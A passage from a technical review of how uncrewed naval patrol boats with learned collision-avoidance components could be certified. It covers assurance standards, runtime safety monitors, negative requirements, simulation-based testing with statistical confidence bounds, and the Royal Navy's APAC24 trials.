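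They apply the scheme to a collision-avoidance system that uses a deep neural network to identify objects in camera images. On a fully autonomous vessel, the system is at level A1 because nobody approves its decisions. They put it in Class 2, assuming that the network does not learn at sea and that other inputs, such as radar, back up the cameras. The patrol boat's network would get the same labels. But if its radar slowly lost sensitivity, it would be a poor backup on a dark night, and the labels would not change.

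Barker and colleagues then work out what developers would have to do about one property, "specifiability". Developers would need enough data, covering the right objects, weather, places and backgrounds. They would also need written rules for labelling the images, several independent labellers, and random checks on the labels. These steps would catch some real problems, such as when a paddler is clinging to a capsized kayak and one person labels it "kayak" while another labels it "swimmer", so that the network learns from both. But their worked example contains no numbers. They call for a minimum number of labellers without specifying it, so the builder and certifier still have to decide how much is enough.

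The example also conflates learning with prediction. Barker and colleagues describe the second of three stages in building an AI system as learning from data, then match it to the vessel's prediction of what is around it. But the learning happens ashore before delivery, while the prediction happens at sea. Careful labelling is evidence about the learning, but it does not show that the network works with spray on the lens.

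TR 5469 is guidance and sets no binding requirements. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* describes this guidance as the foundation for a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, its first part will contain requirements, including some for using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. A third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. No part seems to have been published since, so for now the two sides have to agree on methods for each boat.

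### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives the most detailed method for assuring the learned component itself. It divides the work into six stages. Each produces evidence and part of the argument for the safety case, and a problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For the patrol boat's camera network, the stages might go as follows.

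*Scoping* starts from the hazard analysis of the whole boat. At 20 knots the boat needs about 171 metres to confirm a contact and stop. If the navy wants it to stop at least 50 metres short of a kayak, it has to detect the kayak at 221 metres. The team rounds this up to 225 metres and assigns detection to the camera network in daylight and to a thermal camera at night.

The next stage turns this into *machine learning safety requirements*, which the team can test on the network alone. One might require the network to find a kayak at 225 metres in at least 97 out of 100 images and give its bearing to within half a degree. The team has to justify the 97 per cent, for example by showing that the tracking software can tolerate a few missed images in a row. Other requirements would cover robustness to rain, low sun and a tilting horizon.

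*Data management* comes third. The data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the team uses the hazard log to help decide what this means. TR 5469 suggests checking that every risk in the hazard analysis has matching data, that the data cover all reasonable variations of the situation, that there are enough data, and that small changes to an image don't change the result. Thousands of pictures of bright red kayaks on a calm lake would fail the second check. The team also sets aside some of the data for verification, where the people training the network cannot see them.

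In the fourth stage, *model learning*, developers train several candidate networks, choose one and record why. In the fifth, *verification*, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen network on the data set aside. If it detects the kayak in all of 3,000 test encounters, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about one in 1,000. This holds only if the encounters are independent of one another and resemble those the boat will have. If the 3,000 images all come from one afternoon's filming of the same kayak, they are closer to a single encounter.

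The last stage is *deployment*. The team installs the network on the boat's computer, connects it to the boat's cameras and tests it again. They also check the assumptions from the earlier stages and decide how the rest of the boat will deal with the remaining errors. A network that passed every test on a workstation may run at half the speed aboard, so that confirming a contact takes ten seconds instead of five. At 20 knots, the boat travels another 51 metres in those extra five seconds.

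AMLAS suits the camera network because a person can look at a picture and say whether it contains a kayak. Paterson and colleagues also use an object detector as their example, for a self-driving car. The planner's decisions are much harder to judge, because two experienced officers might turn away from the same ferry in different directions and both might be safe. TR 5469 acknowledges that engineers may struggle to find a reliable source of right answers for systems that learn by trial and error.

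Barker and colleagues object more broadly that AMLAS is still evolving, does not yet suit the highest SILs, and concentrates on failures specific to machine learning at the expense of wider mistakes in a system's life cycle. This fairly describes its scope, and York has a companion method, SACE, for whole autonomous systems. The lack of naval results is a bigger weakness. The defence company Thales has applied AMLAS to naval cameras and other electro-optic sensors. In an April talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026) described assurance that becomes stricter as human control decreases, with health monitoring and watchdogs built in. Thales used STPA to look for hazards from malfunctions and the approach of ISO 21448 for hazards from using the sensors in unsuitable conditions. The summary of the talk gives no test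 results, so it does not show how well the method worked.

### What British defence policy requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is its principal policy on the safe and responsible use of AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, the policy requires teams to ensure that an AI system performs reliably within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), to monitor its performance continuously, and to include its risks in the wider safety case. The ministry's newer guidance for industry recommends *system cards*, which record a system's risks and operating environment in one place. Burges Salmon notes that suppliers need evidence about the whole system as well as scores for the model. For the patrol boat, that would mean showing that the boat slows down in time,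 in addition to reporting the network's 97 per cent score.

Bain also refers to a Software Integrity Policy in British naval certification. Rules for conventional software remain useful because much of an AI system is conventional. For example, the libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code, and TR 5469 puts them in Class 1 even when the network is in Class 2 or 3.

None of this provides a method for assuring a learned planner, and other regulators don't have one either. In a notice on AI in military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) states that it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the risks "without architectural mitigation". The designer therefore has to arrange the system so that safety does not depend on the AI alone.

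### What the boat must never do

Designers must define a planner's limits before they can enforce them. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Fasano and Silva (2026) observe that requirements usually state what a system must do. They argue that AI also needs *negative requirements*, which state what it must not do under any conditions. Programme teams would derive these from hazards and policy, trace them through the design, and retest them whenever the software changes. Separate software, which Fasano and Silva call a "sidecar", would enforce them even when the mission software changed.

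The patrol boat's list might include these:

- never go faster than a speed from which the boat can stop within the distance at which its sensors can reliably detect a kayak;
- never leave the patrol area without the supervisor's permission;
- never start the engines while a maintainer has locked them off.

A certifier can check each of these without understanding how the planner works, and they remain valid if the builder replaces the planner. This also fills a gap that Barker and colleagues see in STPA, which they say often finds hazards without turning them into verifiable requirements.

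Keeping every rule "under any conditions" is difficult in practice. If a ferry loses its steering and the only clear water is outside the patrol area, the boat has to break one rule to keep another, so the rules need an order of priority. They also have to refer to things the boat can measure. "Never hit a kayak" is a goal that software cannot check in advance. Software can check "never steer within 50 metres of a tracked craft", but this does not protect a kayak that the boat has failed to track. Positive requirements, which state what the boat must do, are still necessary because a boat that switched off its engines in the middle of the shipping lane would satisfy all three rules above.

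Fasano and Silva wrote mainly about underwater vehicles and applied their framework to a representative programme on paper, without testing any algorithms. Their argument is sound within these limits, but whether the sidecar can enforce a rule depends on its design and the information it receives.

### A planner with and without a monitor

Barker and colleagues advise against using Class 3 technology by itself in safety functions. They suggest "reducing" its class by restricting where it operates and its ability to learn there, having a simpler system check its decisions, and adding a fallback for when it behaves unexpectedly. If the patrol boat's planner was originally designed to keep learning at sea, the builder would first have to freeze it, because TR 5469 allows AI with any influence on a safety function to learn only during development.

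A checking system, usually called a *monitor*, makes safety depend less on the planner. It does not change the planner's class, because the planner remains just as hard to understand. TR 5469 more accurately describes adding a monitor as a design change that moves the AI to usage level C. The monitor now performs the safety function, so a bad planner only makes the monitor intervene more often.

On the patrol boat, the monitor might check the planner's command twice a second. It calculates where the command would put the boat half a second later, and whether the boat could still stop from there at least 30 metres short of every craft in its path. If it could, the monitor passes the command on; otherwise it orders a full stop. At 20 knots the boat covers 5 metres in half a second and needs 120 metres to stop, so the monitor orders a stop when a stationary kayak is less than 155 metres ahead.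 The boat will therefore stop short of the kayak even if the planner's command is wrong.

Engineers can prove this step by step. The boat starts in a position from which it can stop safely, every command that passes the check leaves it in another such position, and a command that fails the check triggers the stop. TR 5469 describes mathematical methods for working out such safe regions when a system responds slowly, as a boat does. The monitor is also short enough for developers to specify in advance and build to IEC 61508, which gives the two designs very different safety arguments:

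| | Learned planner alone | Learned planner with a verified monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder has to show | Every choice the planner might make is safe enough | The monitor, the fallback and the information they use are good enough |
| Specification | Mostly implicit in the training data | Written in advance for the monitor |
| Effect of a bad choice near a tracked kayak | Possible collision | The boat stops |
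| Effect of an undetected kayak | Possible collision | Possible collision |

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. It assumes that the boat stops in 120 metres. If weed on the hull and a following sea increase this to 160, a boat that brakes 150 metres from the kayak will hit it. It also assumes that the kayak stays where it is. The boat takes about 23 seconds to stop, and someone paddling towards it at 4 knots covers around 47 metres in that time, which is more than the 30-metre margin. The monitor therefore has to assume a maximum speed for each kind of craft and allow for it.

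The proof also assumes that stopping is safe, which may not be true if a ferry is close behind. The monitor would then need a second option, such as turning into clear water, and would have to check that this option was still available before passing the planner's command. Under the COLREGs, a vessel with the right of way should normally hold its course and speed, so an unexpected stop may confuse the ferry that is trying to avoid it.

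Enlarging every margin to solve this problem could restrict the learned component too much. TR 5469 warns that crude limits can leave such a component merely imitating the limiter. For example, if the monitor kept the patrol boat 500 metres from every craft, the boat would be stationary for most of a busy Saturday afternoon in August.

### When the monitor cannot see the kayak

Bad information is the most serious threat, because it can make the planner and the monitor fail at once. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous choice once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these choices. If these failures are independent, a dangerous choice gets through once in 100,000 hours, or once every 25 years for a boat that spends 4,000 hours a year at sea. Now suppose that one dangerous choice in 20 happens because a craft is missing from the picture that both programs use. The monitor will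 miss all of these, so one gets through every 2,000 hours, or twice a year. A better monitor would hardly change this figure.

The builder can give the monitor its own sensors, such as a thermal camera with a separate processor. TR 5469 also describes *input monitors*, which try to recognise when an image is unlike anything in the training data. These are useful, but many of them also rely on machine learning, and TR 5469 warns that networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the camera network to report its own failure to recognise a kayak.

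The first negative requirement on the patrol boat's list offers stronger protection. If the monitor is given the maximum distance at which the sensors can reliably detect a kayak in the present conditions, it can limit the boat's speed accordingly. For example, it would hold the boat to 12 knots when the cameras cannot detect a kayak beyond 150 metres. The detection distance has to come from measurements, such as the AMLAS verification tests and the check of the radar echo from a harbour buoy before each patrol. A monitor removes most of the need to prove that the planner is safe, but almost as much evidence is still needed about the sensors and the camera network.

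Earlier work supports this kind of design. McCloskey and colleagues (2019) recommended using conventional software to enforce a safe envelope around the AI. Woods and Crabb (2021) describe several layers of protection on the Royal Navy's APAC24, ranging from SIL-certified systems to procedures for the people in charge. Their argument covers trials and experiments, where people can clear the water first. A boat on routine patrol among kayaks could not rely on that protection.

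### Crawl, walk, run

The builder can leave some of the proof until after the vessel first goes to sea. Barker and colleagues propose a "crawl, walk, run" strategy, in which a vessel starts under close human control in a narrow set of conditions and gains autonomy as the evidence grows. The planner would begin at level A2, with a person approving its decisions, and move to A1 once it had met stricter criteria. Bain describes routes to certification at degree 4 that could serve as steps in this process.

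One option is to operate the vessel in a cleared range. It can navigate by itself as long as no other traffic is within 3 nautical miles, or it has shown that it can keep to a predicted time and distance of closest approach to other traffic. If either condition fails, an operator must be able to take over. A ferry and the patrol boat approaching each other at 20 knots each would take four and a half minutes to cover 3 miles, which gives the supervisor reasonable time. But on most days there is other traffic within 3 miles of a naval base, so under the first condition the boat could seldom navigate by itself on its normal patrol.

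Another route allows autonomy among other vessels if the system has proved that it can detect an uncharted object at "adequate range and/or" work out how close the object will come. Bain gives no figure for "adequate", which is reasonable because the range needed depends on the boat's speed. The "and/or" is harder to justify, because a boat that detects a kayak in good time but misjudges its path may still hit it. The patrol boat should have to prove both abilities.

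Moving up a step is justified only if the evidence from the previous step applies to the next. A hundred hours in a cleared range can show that the engines respond, the radio link holds and the monitor does not keep stopping the boat for no reason. They provide almost no evidence of how the planner handles kayaks, because the range has none. The builder could gather that evidence safely by having a coxswain aboard steer through normal traffic while the planner runs without control of the boat, and recording what the planner would have done.

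A supervisor's approval can also hide the planner's mistakes. If the supervisor corrects twenty bad turns in a month and the boat has no collisions, its record looks the same as that of a boat whose planner made no mistakes. The navy therefore needs to log every correction, the reason for it, and what the planner would have done next. It should also decide before the month begins how many corrections would keep the boat from moving up.

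## What simulation can prove

At 20 encounters a day, the patrol boat would need 200 years at sea to have a million encounters, so sea time alone cannot show that it meets a limit of one collision in a million. Most of the encounters would also be easy. Sun, Zhao and Fu note in *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) that records of ship movements consist overwhelmingly of routine navigation and that near misses are rare.

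Encounters at sea are also hard to repeat. If the boat turns late for a yacht one evening and the builder changes the software, a proper check of the change would need the same yacht in the same place, with the same light and swell. Oliver considers this very unlikely, and contrasts it with models of fluid flow, which engineers can check in a wind tunnel as often as they like. Staging encounters can help, but only to a degree. Woodger-Smith, Howe and Morphew (2020), in *A process for developing a regulatory framework*, accept that sea trials give good evidence, but say that complex encounters take a lot of resources to arrange and that outside events can interfere with them. Some encounters, such as a near miss with a real kayaker at night, would also be too dangerous to stage.

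A simulator can stage an encounter between a boat and a kayak thousands of times. If the simulated boat hits the kayak, the builder has found a fault in either the boat or the simulator, and can rerun the encounter to find out which. If the boat never hits the kayak, the result is harder to interpret.

### Oliver's proposal

Regulators already accept computer models for some purposes. IMO guidance lets makers of ballast water treatment systems use simulated water flow to scale a design up or down, provided experiments confirm the model's accuracy. Oliver proposes a similar use of simulation for a decision engine, where far more is at stake.

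The team would first *validate* the simulator, which means showing that it matches reality closely enough for its purpose. They would then connect the decision engine and run it through thousands of encounters. Oliver warns against relying on the "perfect" textbook crossing, because real crossings vary. The location has to vary too, because tests in a simulated Solent show only that the boat can cope with the Solent. Traffic, weather and sensor performance should also change from run to run, since sensors may work badly in rain, deteriorate with age or fail completely. For the patrol boat, some runs would include the weak radar and the camera mount that is three degrees out of line.

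The team would run each scenario many times with small differences and look at the extremes as well as the average. An average passing distance of 200 metres does not make the ship safe if one run in a thousand passes at 15 metres.

Checks at sea come last. The team can start with a scale model if the risk justifies one, then test the full-size boat in quiet water with fixed objects, placed targets and whatever else passes. It then tests the boat among other water users in more complex conditions. Throughout, the team records the same quantities as in the simulator, such as position, speed through the water, tide, waves and radar tracks, and collects as much data as possible from the other vessels.

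Oliver wants the simulator to run faster than real time, and criticises existing British tests for using REMBRANDT, a simulator designed primarily to train seafarers. Training has to run at natural speed, but software can be tested faster, which matters when there are many runs. Three million ten-minute encounters would take 57 years in real time. A hundred computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, could finish them in about 50 hours.

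Fast simulation doesn't suit every part of the patrol boat's system. The camera network needs realistic images, and producing ten of them for every simulated second takes far more computing than moving dots across a chart. A simulator can skip the images and give the planner the kayak's exact position, but then the test can't show whether the cameras would have missed it. It would make sense to test the planner in fast runs, with realistic errors added to the positions it receives, and the cameras in slower ones. Tests of the boat's supervisor still call for real-time simulators, because a person can't think a hundred times faster.

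### The Synthetic Environment Assurance Service

BMT, a British maritime consultancy, owns REMBRANDT and uses it for its Synthetic Environment Assurance Service (SEAS). In 2020, Woodger-Smith and colleagues at BMT described the Naval Authority's plan for such tests. The owner would write a "Navigation Submission" explaining how the vessel complies with the COLREGs and how it navigates without satellite positioning. The vessel's system, including any human operators, would then make a series of short simulated voyages with realistic encounters.

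According to Bain, only a Recognised Organisation, an independent body that the Naval Authority accepts for this work, may carry out the assessment. A 2024 notice sets the requirements for these organisations. In June 2023, BMT (2023) described itself as the only one that the Ministry of Defence recognised for the work.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Howe and Alexander, 2023) describes how BMT tailors its tests to the vessel and its task, tests the vessel's decisions, and analyses where it did well and badly. The resulting report helps the certifying authority define an *operational envelope*, the limits within which the whole vessel may work. The developer can then improve the software and have it tested again to seek a wider envelope. In one such test, according to BMT's project page, experienced master mariners assessed each scenario against the COLREGs.

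The report goes to the operator and the Naval Authority, and Bain treats it as evidence for one of the routes to degree 4. It may include geographic or situational caveats. For example, the patrol boat's report might cover the approaches to the base in good visibility but exclude the harbour entrance and fog.

The best-documented case is ARCIMS, an uncrewed boat from Atlas Elektronik UK that the Ministry of Defence owns. BMT's *New collaboration advances autonomous maritime navigation* (2025) reports that its navigation system went through an approved syllabus of tailored tests. Specialist navigators wrote scenarios to catch unusual COLREG cases, and the developers learned from these where to improve later versions. The company's principal software engineer also heard several times that the boat was making safe decisions. BMT does not publish how many scenarios there were, how many the system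 failed or how badly. Its account is good evidence that the process finds weaknesses, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe ARCIMS is.

The simulator's own approval is also easy to overrate, because DNV's simulator classes are meant for training people. REMBRANDT holds classes A, B, C and S. Class A, the most demanding, covers all the work on a ship's bridge, including manoeuvring in restricted waters. Oliver thinks that only class A or B would be adequate for autonomous systems. But a trainee can learn from a radar picture that looks about right, whereas software that has to pick out a kayak's faint echo needs that echo to have the right strength.

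BMT is independent of the boat's builder but not of the test criteria. BMT's *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems* explains that the Naval Authority took its rules for certifying COLREG compliance from a guide that BMT wrote. Experts from the Royal Navy and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency reviewed the guide, which reduces the risk that it misinterprets the COLREGs, but any remaining misinterpretation could affect both the tests and the marking. A check by a second organisation would therefore be useful. Another British project, the Maritime Autonomy Assurance Testbed, led by the National Physical Laboratory and Lloyd's Register, might eventually provide one.

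### Scoring a manoeuvre

Master mariners can judge a few hundred runs, but hardly three million, so a computer has to score most of them. The usual starting point is the *closest point of approach* (CPA), the point at which two vessels will be nearest each other if both hold their course and speed. The distance between them there is the DCPA, and the time until they reach it is the TCPA. If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to the boat and **v** is its relative velocity, then:

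TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

DCPA = |**r** + TCPA × **v**|

Suppose the patrol boat is heading north at 20 knots, and a ferry 2 nautical miles to the north and 2 to the east is heading west at 18 knots. The TCPA is 6.3 minutes and the DCPA is 0.15 nautical miles, or about 275 metres. The ferry is on the boat's starboard side, so under Rule 15 the boat has to give way. If it turns to starboard with four minutes left and passes 900 metres behind the ferry, the computer can record both the time left and the passing distance.

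Distance alone is a poor measure of compliance. The boat might pass 600 metres from the ferry but cut across its bow, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid if circumstances allow. Engineers can partly address this with a *ship domain*, which *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes as a region around a ship that other ships should not enter. The domain's shape usually depends on the situation, so it can extend further ahead of the ferry than behind it.

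Other measures are based more directly on the rules. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) translates COLREG duties into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. For example, "avoid collision" becomes "at no time do these two vessels collide". The study uses these formulas to score a vessel separately on giving way, holding course and speed, and avoiding collision. Separate scores can show that a boat stayed far from every ferry but swerved when it should have held its course.

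The formulas still need numbers that the rules do not supply. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the 41 COLREG rules, written for human seafarers, lack measurable quantities for judging compliance. Rule 8 requires action "in ample time", and Rule 16 requires "early and substantial action". Whether the patrol boat's turn at four minutes complies depends on whether "ample" means three minutes or five. One number would not suit every case, because four minutes may be plenty for a single ferry in open water but late if a yacht is blocking the way to starboard. Woodger-Smith and colleagues add that the rules have to be read together with the ordinary practice of good seamen, which nobody has written down as a formula.

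The same phrase appears in BMT's answer to how safe is safe enough, where Howe and Alexander would tolerate a bad decision by the software if it leaves "ample time for a competent human operator to intervene". This is easier to measure. The navy could put 20 supervisors in a real-time simulator, give each an unexpected failure and time their responses. Suppose the slowest takes 45 seconds to understand the problem and order a stop. At 20 knots the boat covers about 460 metres in that time and needs another 120 to stop, so the supervisor would have to know about a stationary kayak at 580 metres. The builder only requires the cameras to find one at 225 metres. At that speed the supervisor is almost no safeguard against hitting kayaks, though they may be a useful one against hitting ferries, which are visible for miles.

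For the other thresholds, the builder and certifier should agree on figures before the tests and then publish the full spread of results, because a pass rate alone can change a good deal with the definition of "ample". Mariners could review a sample of the runs, especially those close to a threshold. If two of them marked the same runs separately, the certifier would also learn how often experts disagree.

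### Searching for failures

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) distinguish several purposes of simulation in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. *Testing* checks a system in selected situations, while *verification* proves that it behaves properly in every situation within stated limits. *Falsification* searches for a situation in which the system fails. *Failure probability estimation* calculates how often it will fail, given how likely each situation is.

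In their own falsification experiment, an AI tester controlled two simulated ships and learned to steer them into a third, which had a simplified collision-avoidance system. Each attacking ship could change course up to five times, and the tester lost points for abrupt changes, so that the attackers moved fairly naturally. The tester caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations.

Real ships seldom try to hit anyone, so this does not mean that the system would collide in 68 per cent of real encounters. The 32 situations without a collision do not prove the system's skill either, because in some of them the attackers were too slow or too far away to reach their target. Different testers also found different failures. Two other learning methods found fewer collisions in the first comparison, 58 and 54, but the one that found 54 caught a collision that the other two methods had missed.

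Sitorus and colleagues then changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard. The number of collisions fell to 19, but the tester had never been trained against the new version. After further training against both versions, the tester caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations. A builder who changes the patrol boat's software and reruns an old set of difficult encounters could see a similar drop and wrongly conclude that the new software is much safer.

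Sun and colleagues tried to make test encounters more realistic. They trained a generative model on a year of AIS data from two traffic flows in the Singapore Strait, then used it to produce new ship tracks that resemble the real ones. They took 192 tracks from each flow and shifted them in time by up to five minutes either way, which gave about 774,000 possible crossings. They kept the crossings that brought the ships within about 93 metres of each other and met further conditions on DCPA and TCPA.

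The method would give the patrol boat's builder far more close encounters than the records contain. But the ships follow fixed tracks, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not fully capture how vessels react to each other. The typical ship in their data was about 95 metres long in one flow and 183 metres in the other. Kayaks don't carry AIS, so a library built from AIS data alone would leave out the craft that the patrol boat is most likely to fail to detect.

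Simulated ships can also react. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, built ones that monitor the applicable rules and plan a course accordingly. When all the traffic was made up of these ships, there were no collisions and about 97 per cent reached their destinations. They make good background traffic, but a boat that copes with them may still not cope with a tired skipper who ignores the rules. Krasowski and colleagues therefore also include recorded tracks and tracks designed to be dangerous. They found no standard for simulating interactive traffic at sea, so results from two simulators may not be comparable.

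None of these three studies checked its results against the same encounters at sea. They are useful for finding faults and building tests, but none gives a collision rate that a navy could enter in a risk matrix.

### Three million runs

Many papers report far fewer encounters, all of them successful. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), for instance, describes four encounter scenarios adapted from the Imazu cases, a common benchmark, and reports that the vessel always stayed more than 550 metres from the others. This shows that the method can work, but the evidence that its failure rate is low grows stronger only with the number of encounters completed without failure.

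Suppose the probability of a collision in one run is *p*, and the runs are independent. The probability of *n* runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that this falls below 5 per cent, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so the team can rule out such values with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives the highest value they cannot rule out, which for large *n* is very close to 3/*n*:

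| Runs, all without a collision | Highest collision probability per run that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first row only illustrates the scale of the problem, because four chosen encounters are not a random sample. The last row shows how much evidence Oliver's figure of one in a million would require, if it means one in a million encounters. Ten patrol boats would need 60 years to collect that evidence at sea.

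Three million clean runs also do not prove that there will be no collision. The ten boats will have about a million encounters in their 20 years of service, so the bound still allows for one collision. If a single run in the three million ends in a collision, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million. The builder can fix the fault, but strictly speaking the boat then has new software, so the count of clean runs starts again.

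Even so, the figure is attractive, because Rajabally and Wylie doubt that anyone can put a failure rate on software by ordinary means. But, as with the tests of the camera network, the figure is valid only if the runs are independent and representative. If the team writes 300 encounters and runs each 10,000 times with slightly different waves, it learns a lot about those encounters but very little about any others.

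If the mix of encounters in the simulator differs from the real one, the estimated collision rate can be far too low. Suppose the patrol boat has a weakness that shows only when it meets an unlit kayak at night, and it hits the kayak in one of every 500 such encounters. In the simulator, one encounter in 10,000 is of this kind, so three million runs contain 300 of them. More likely than not, none of the 300 ends in a collision, and the builder reports a rate below one in a million. But in the real approaches, one encounter in 500 is of this kind. The true rate is therefore one collision in 250,000 encounters, four times the limit, and the ten boats will hit a kayak about every five years.

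The builder can avoid this by testing each kind of encounter separately and weighting each result by how common that encounter is. For the unlit kayaks to use up no more than half of the navy's limit, the boat must hit fewer than one in 4,000 of them. About 12,000 runs without a collision against varied, independent kayaks would show this, far fewer than three million. Someone still has to count the real kayaks, probably from the harbour wall with a thermal camera.

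Errors in the simulator are worse, because more runs do not reduce them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator hides a fault that would cause a collision in one real encounter in 1,000. This possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the expected collision rate, ten times the bound from three million clean runs. Beyond a certain point, the team should check the simulator instead of adding more runs.

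### Checking the simulator against the sea

Oliver distinguishes validation from *model verification*, which checks only that a program correctly represents the intended model. *Traceable Virtual Sea Trials in the Marine Robotics Unity Simulator* (2026) put a simulated craft through turning circles and zigzags, the standard manoeuvring tests for ships, and compared the results with recognised international criteria. The approach speeds were steady and all close to the target of 0.83 metres per second. This is good evidence that the simulator is repeatable and behaves plausibly. Measurements on the water are still needed to establish whether a particular boat turns like its simulated version.

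*Towards Real-World Validation of a Physics-Based Ship Motion Prediction Model* (2025) found that researchers had traditionally checked many manoeuvring models against other simulations or scale models, and that few studies had used data from actual ships. To help fill this gap, it used data from a vessel called *Suzaku*.

Tests in a tank show how uneven the errors can be. In *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025), researchers sent a 99-centimetre model ship to the corners of a square, first in simulation and then in calm water, with the same control software:

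| Typical error | In simulation | In the basin |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.031 m/s | 0.036 m/s |
| Position | 0.062 m | 0.180 m |
| Heading | 0.4° | 4.3° |

The researchers considered this acceptable at an early stage, since the ship completed its task with unchanged software. But while the simulation was nearly right about speed, it underestimated the heading error by a factor of ten. A certifier told only that the simulator was "validated" would not know which of its outputs to trust.

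Oliver recommends comparing the uncertainty bands of the simulated and measured results, because both the simulator and the instruments at sea have errors. Suppose the simulator predicts that the patrol boat stops in 120 metres, give or take 10, and trials give 128 metres, give or take 6. The ranges are 110 to 130 and 122 to 134, so they overlap, and the team knows roughly how far off the model may be. If the trials gave 150 metres instead, the ranges would not overlap, and Oliver would call the model essentially useless.

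Overlap alone is not enough, because a prediction of 120 metres, give or take 60, would agree with either trial but be of little use to the builder. The team therefore needs to decide in advance how accurate each quantity has to be. It should then run the safety tests at the unfavourable end of the range, here with a stopping distance of 134 metres, so that the boat does not pass because of an error in its favour.

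For the simulator as a whole, Oliver relies on DNV's recommended practice on simulation models, DNV-RP-0513. Oliver says it takes a risk-based approach and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the team has to know how uncertain the model is. Much of that knowledge comes from understanding how the model was built. Most of the work therefore comes before the first test of the decision engine, as the team gathers evidence for each element, such as the ship, the environment and the physics. Oliver also reports that there is no trusted method for quantifying a simulation model's uncertainty, so the certifier has to judge the evidence as a whole.

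This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a figure like one in a million. The team can state the uncertainty in the patrol boat's stopping distance because it can stop the boat 30 times and measure, and it can do something similar for the radar by towing an empty kayak at different distances on different nights. But it then has to combine dozens of such uncertainties, and some that nobody has thought of, into one figure for the collision rate. That figure should come with a range, and if the team states it honestly, the range may well be wider than the difference between the collision rates of an acceptable boat and an unacceptable one.

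The behaviour of other people is probably the hardest part to validate. A skipper who sees a grey boat with nobody aboard may keep well away or come closer to take a photograph, and neither AIS records nor simulated ships that obey every rule will show how often each happens. The navy can record real encounters and replay them in the simulator to check whether the simulated boat detects the same things and responds in the same way as the real one. Replays are less useful for testing software changes. If the new version turns earlier, the recorded yacht stays on its old track, although a real skipper might have responded to the turn.

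## What sea trials and certified boats have shown

Sea trials let the team watch how other skippers react to an uncrewed naval boat instead of guessing. They also reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the simulator. But trials are slow and expensive, so few are run, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from navies and builders announcing successes.

### The Autonomous Pacific 24

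The fullest public account of certifying an uncrewed naval boat is probably that of the Royal Navy's Autonomous Pacific 24 (APAC24). The navy uses the ordinary Pacific 24, a rigid inflatable boat, for rescues, intercepting drug runners and taking sailors ashore. In June 2020 the navy announced trials of an uncrewed version. BAE Systems developed it with money from NavyX, the navy's unit for trying out autonomous technology.

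Lloyd's Register awarded the boat its certificate for unmanned marine systems in February 2023, according to BAE Systems' *Autonomous RIB awarded Lloyd’s Register Unmanned Marine Systems Certification* (2023). Lloyd's Register's *BAE autonomous RIB awarded LR UMS certification* reports that it was the first for an uncrewed naval vessel. The boat also needed a Workboat Code certificate, but that code had no specific rules for remotely operated boats until December, too late for this boat. In early October the Naval Authority certified the boat at degree 3.

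Crewed boats of this type chase smugglers, so the certificate's restriction to experiments in one predefined area is severe. Baker and Balfour report that APAC24 was one of the first boats the Naval Authority had certified at degree 3, and that nobody had fully explored which ways of meeting its goals would be acceptable.

The demonstrations had the same problem. NavyX's trial plan specified manoeuvres and success criteria, but NavyX wrote it to gather evidence for its own autonomy programme. The regulators had no specific criteria of their own, so a run could meet all of NavyX's criteria without bringing the regulators any closer to a decision.

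A usable criterion for the patrol boat might be that it stops at least 50 metres short of an empty kayak, towed into its path at night on a long line, in 59 approaches out of 59. Fifty-nine runs without a failure are the fewest that give 95 per cent confidence that the boat fails in fewer than one such approach in 20. At ten minutes each, they would take about ten hours. A failure rate of one in 20 is far too high for routine patrols, so a simulator has to supply the many more runs needed to show a lower rate.

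Baker and Balfour note that a small boat is cheap enough to run several times until the certifier is satisfied. The result is misleading if only the last demonstration counts. A boat that fails one approach in ten has a 35 per cent chance of completing a ten-approach demonstration without a failure. If its team can try three times, the chance of at least one flawless demonstration rises to 72 per cent. The certifier should count every run, including those from failed demonstrations.

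APAC24 had its first trials in home waters in November 2024. The Royal Navy (2024) reports that, during a week off Portsmouth, the boat operated in rough seas and snow and made its way around ferries, warships and private boats in the harbour. In the remote-control tests, a Royal Marine steered it from a console aboard the trials ship XV *Patrick Blackett*. In the autonomous tests, it followed manoeuvres and directions the team had programmed beforehand.
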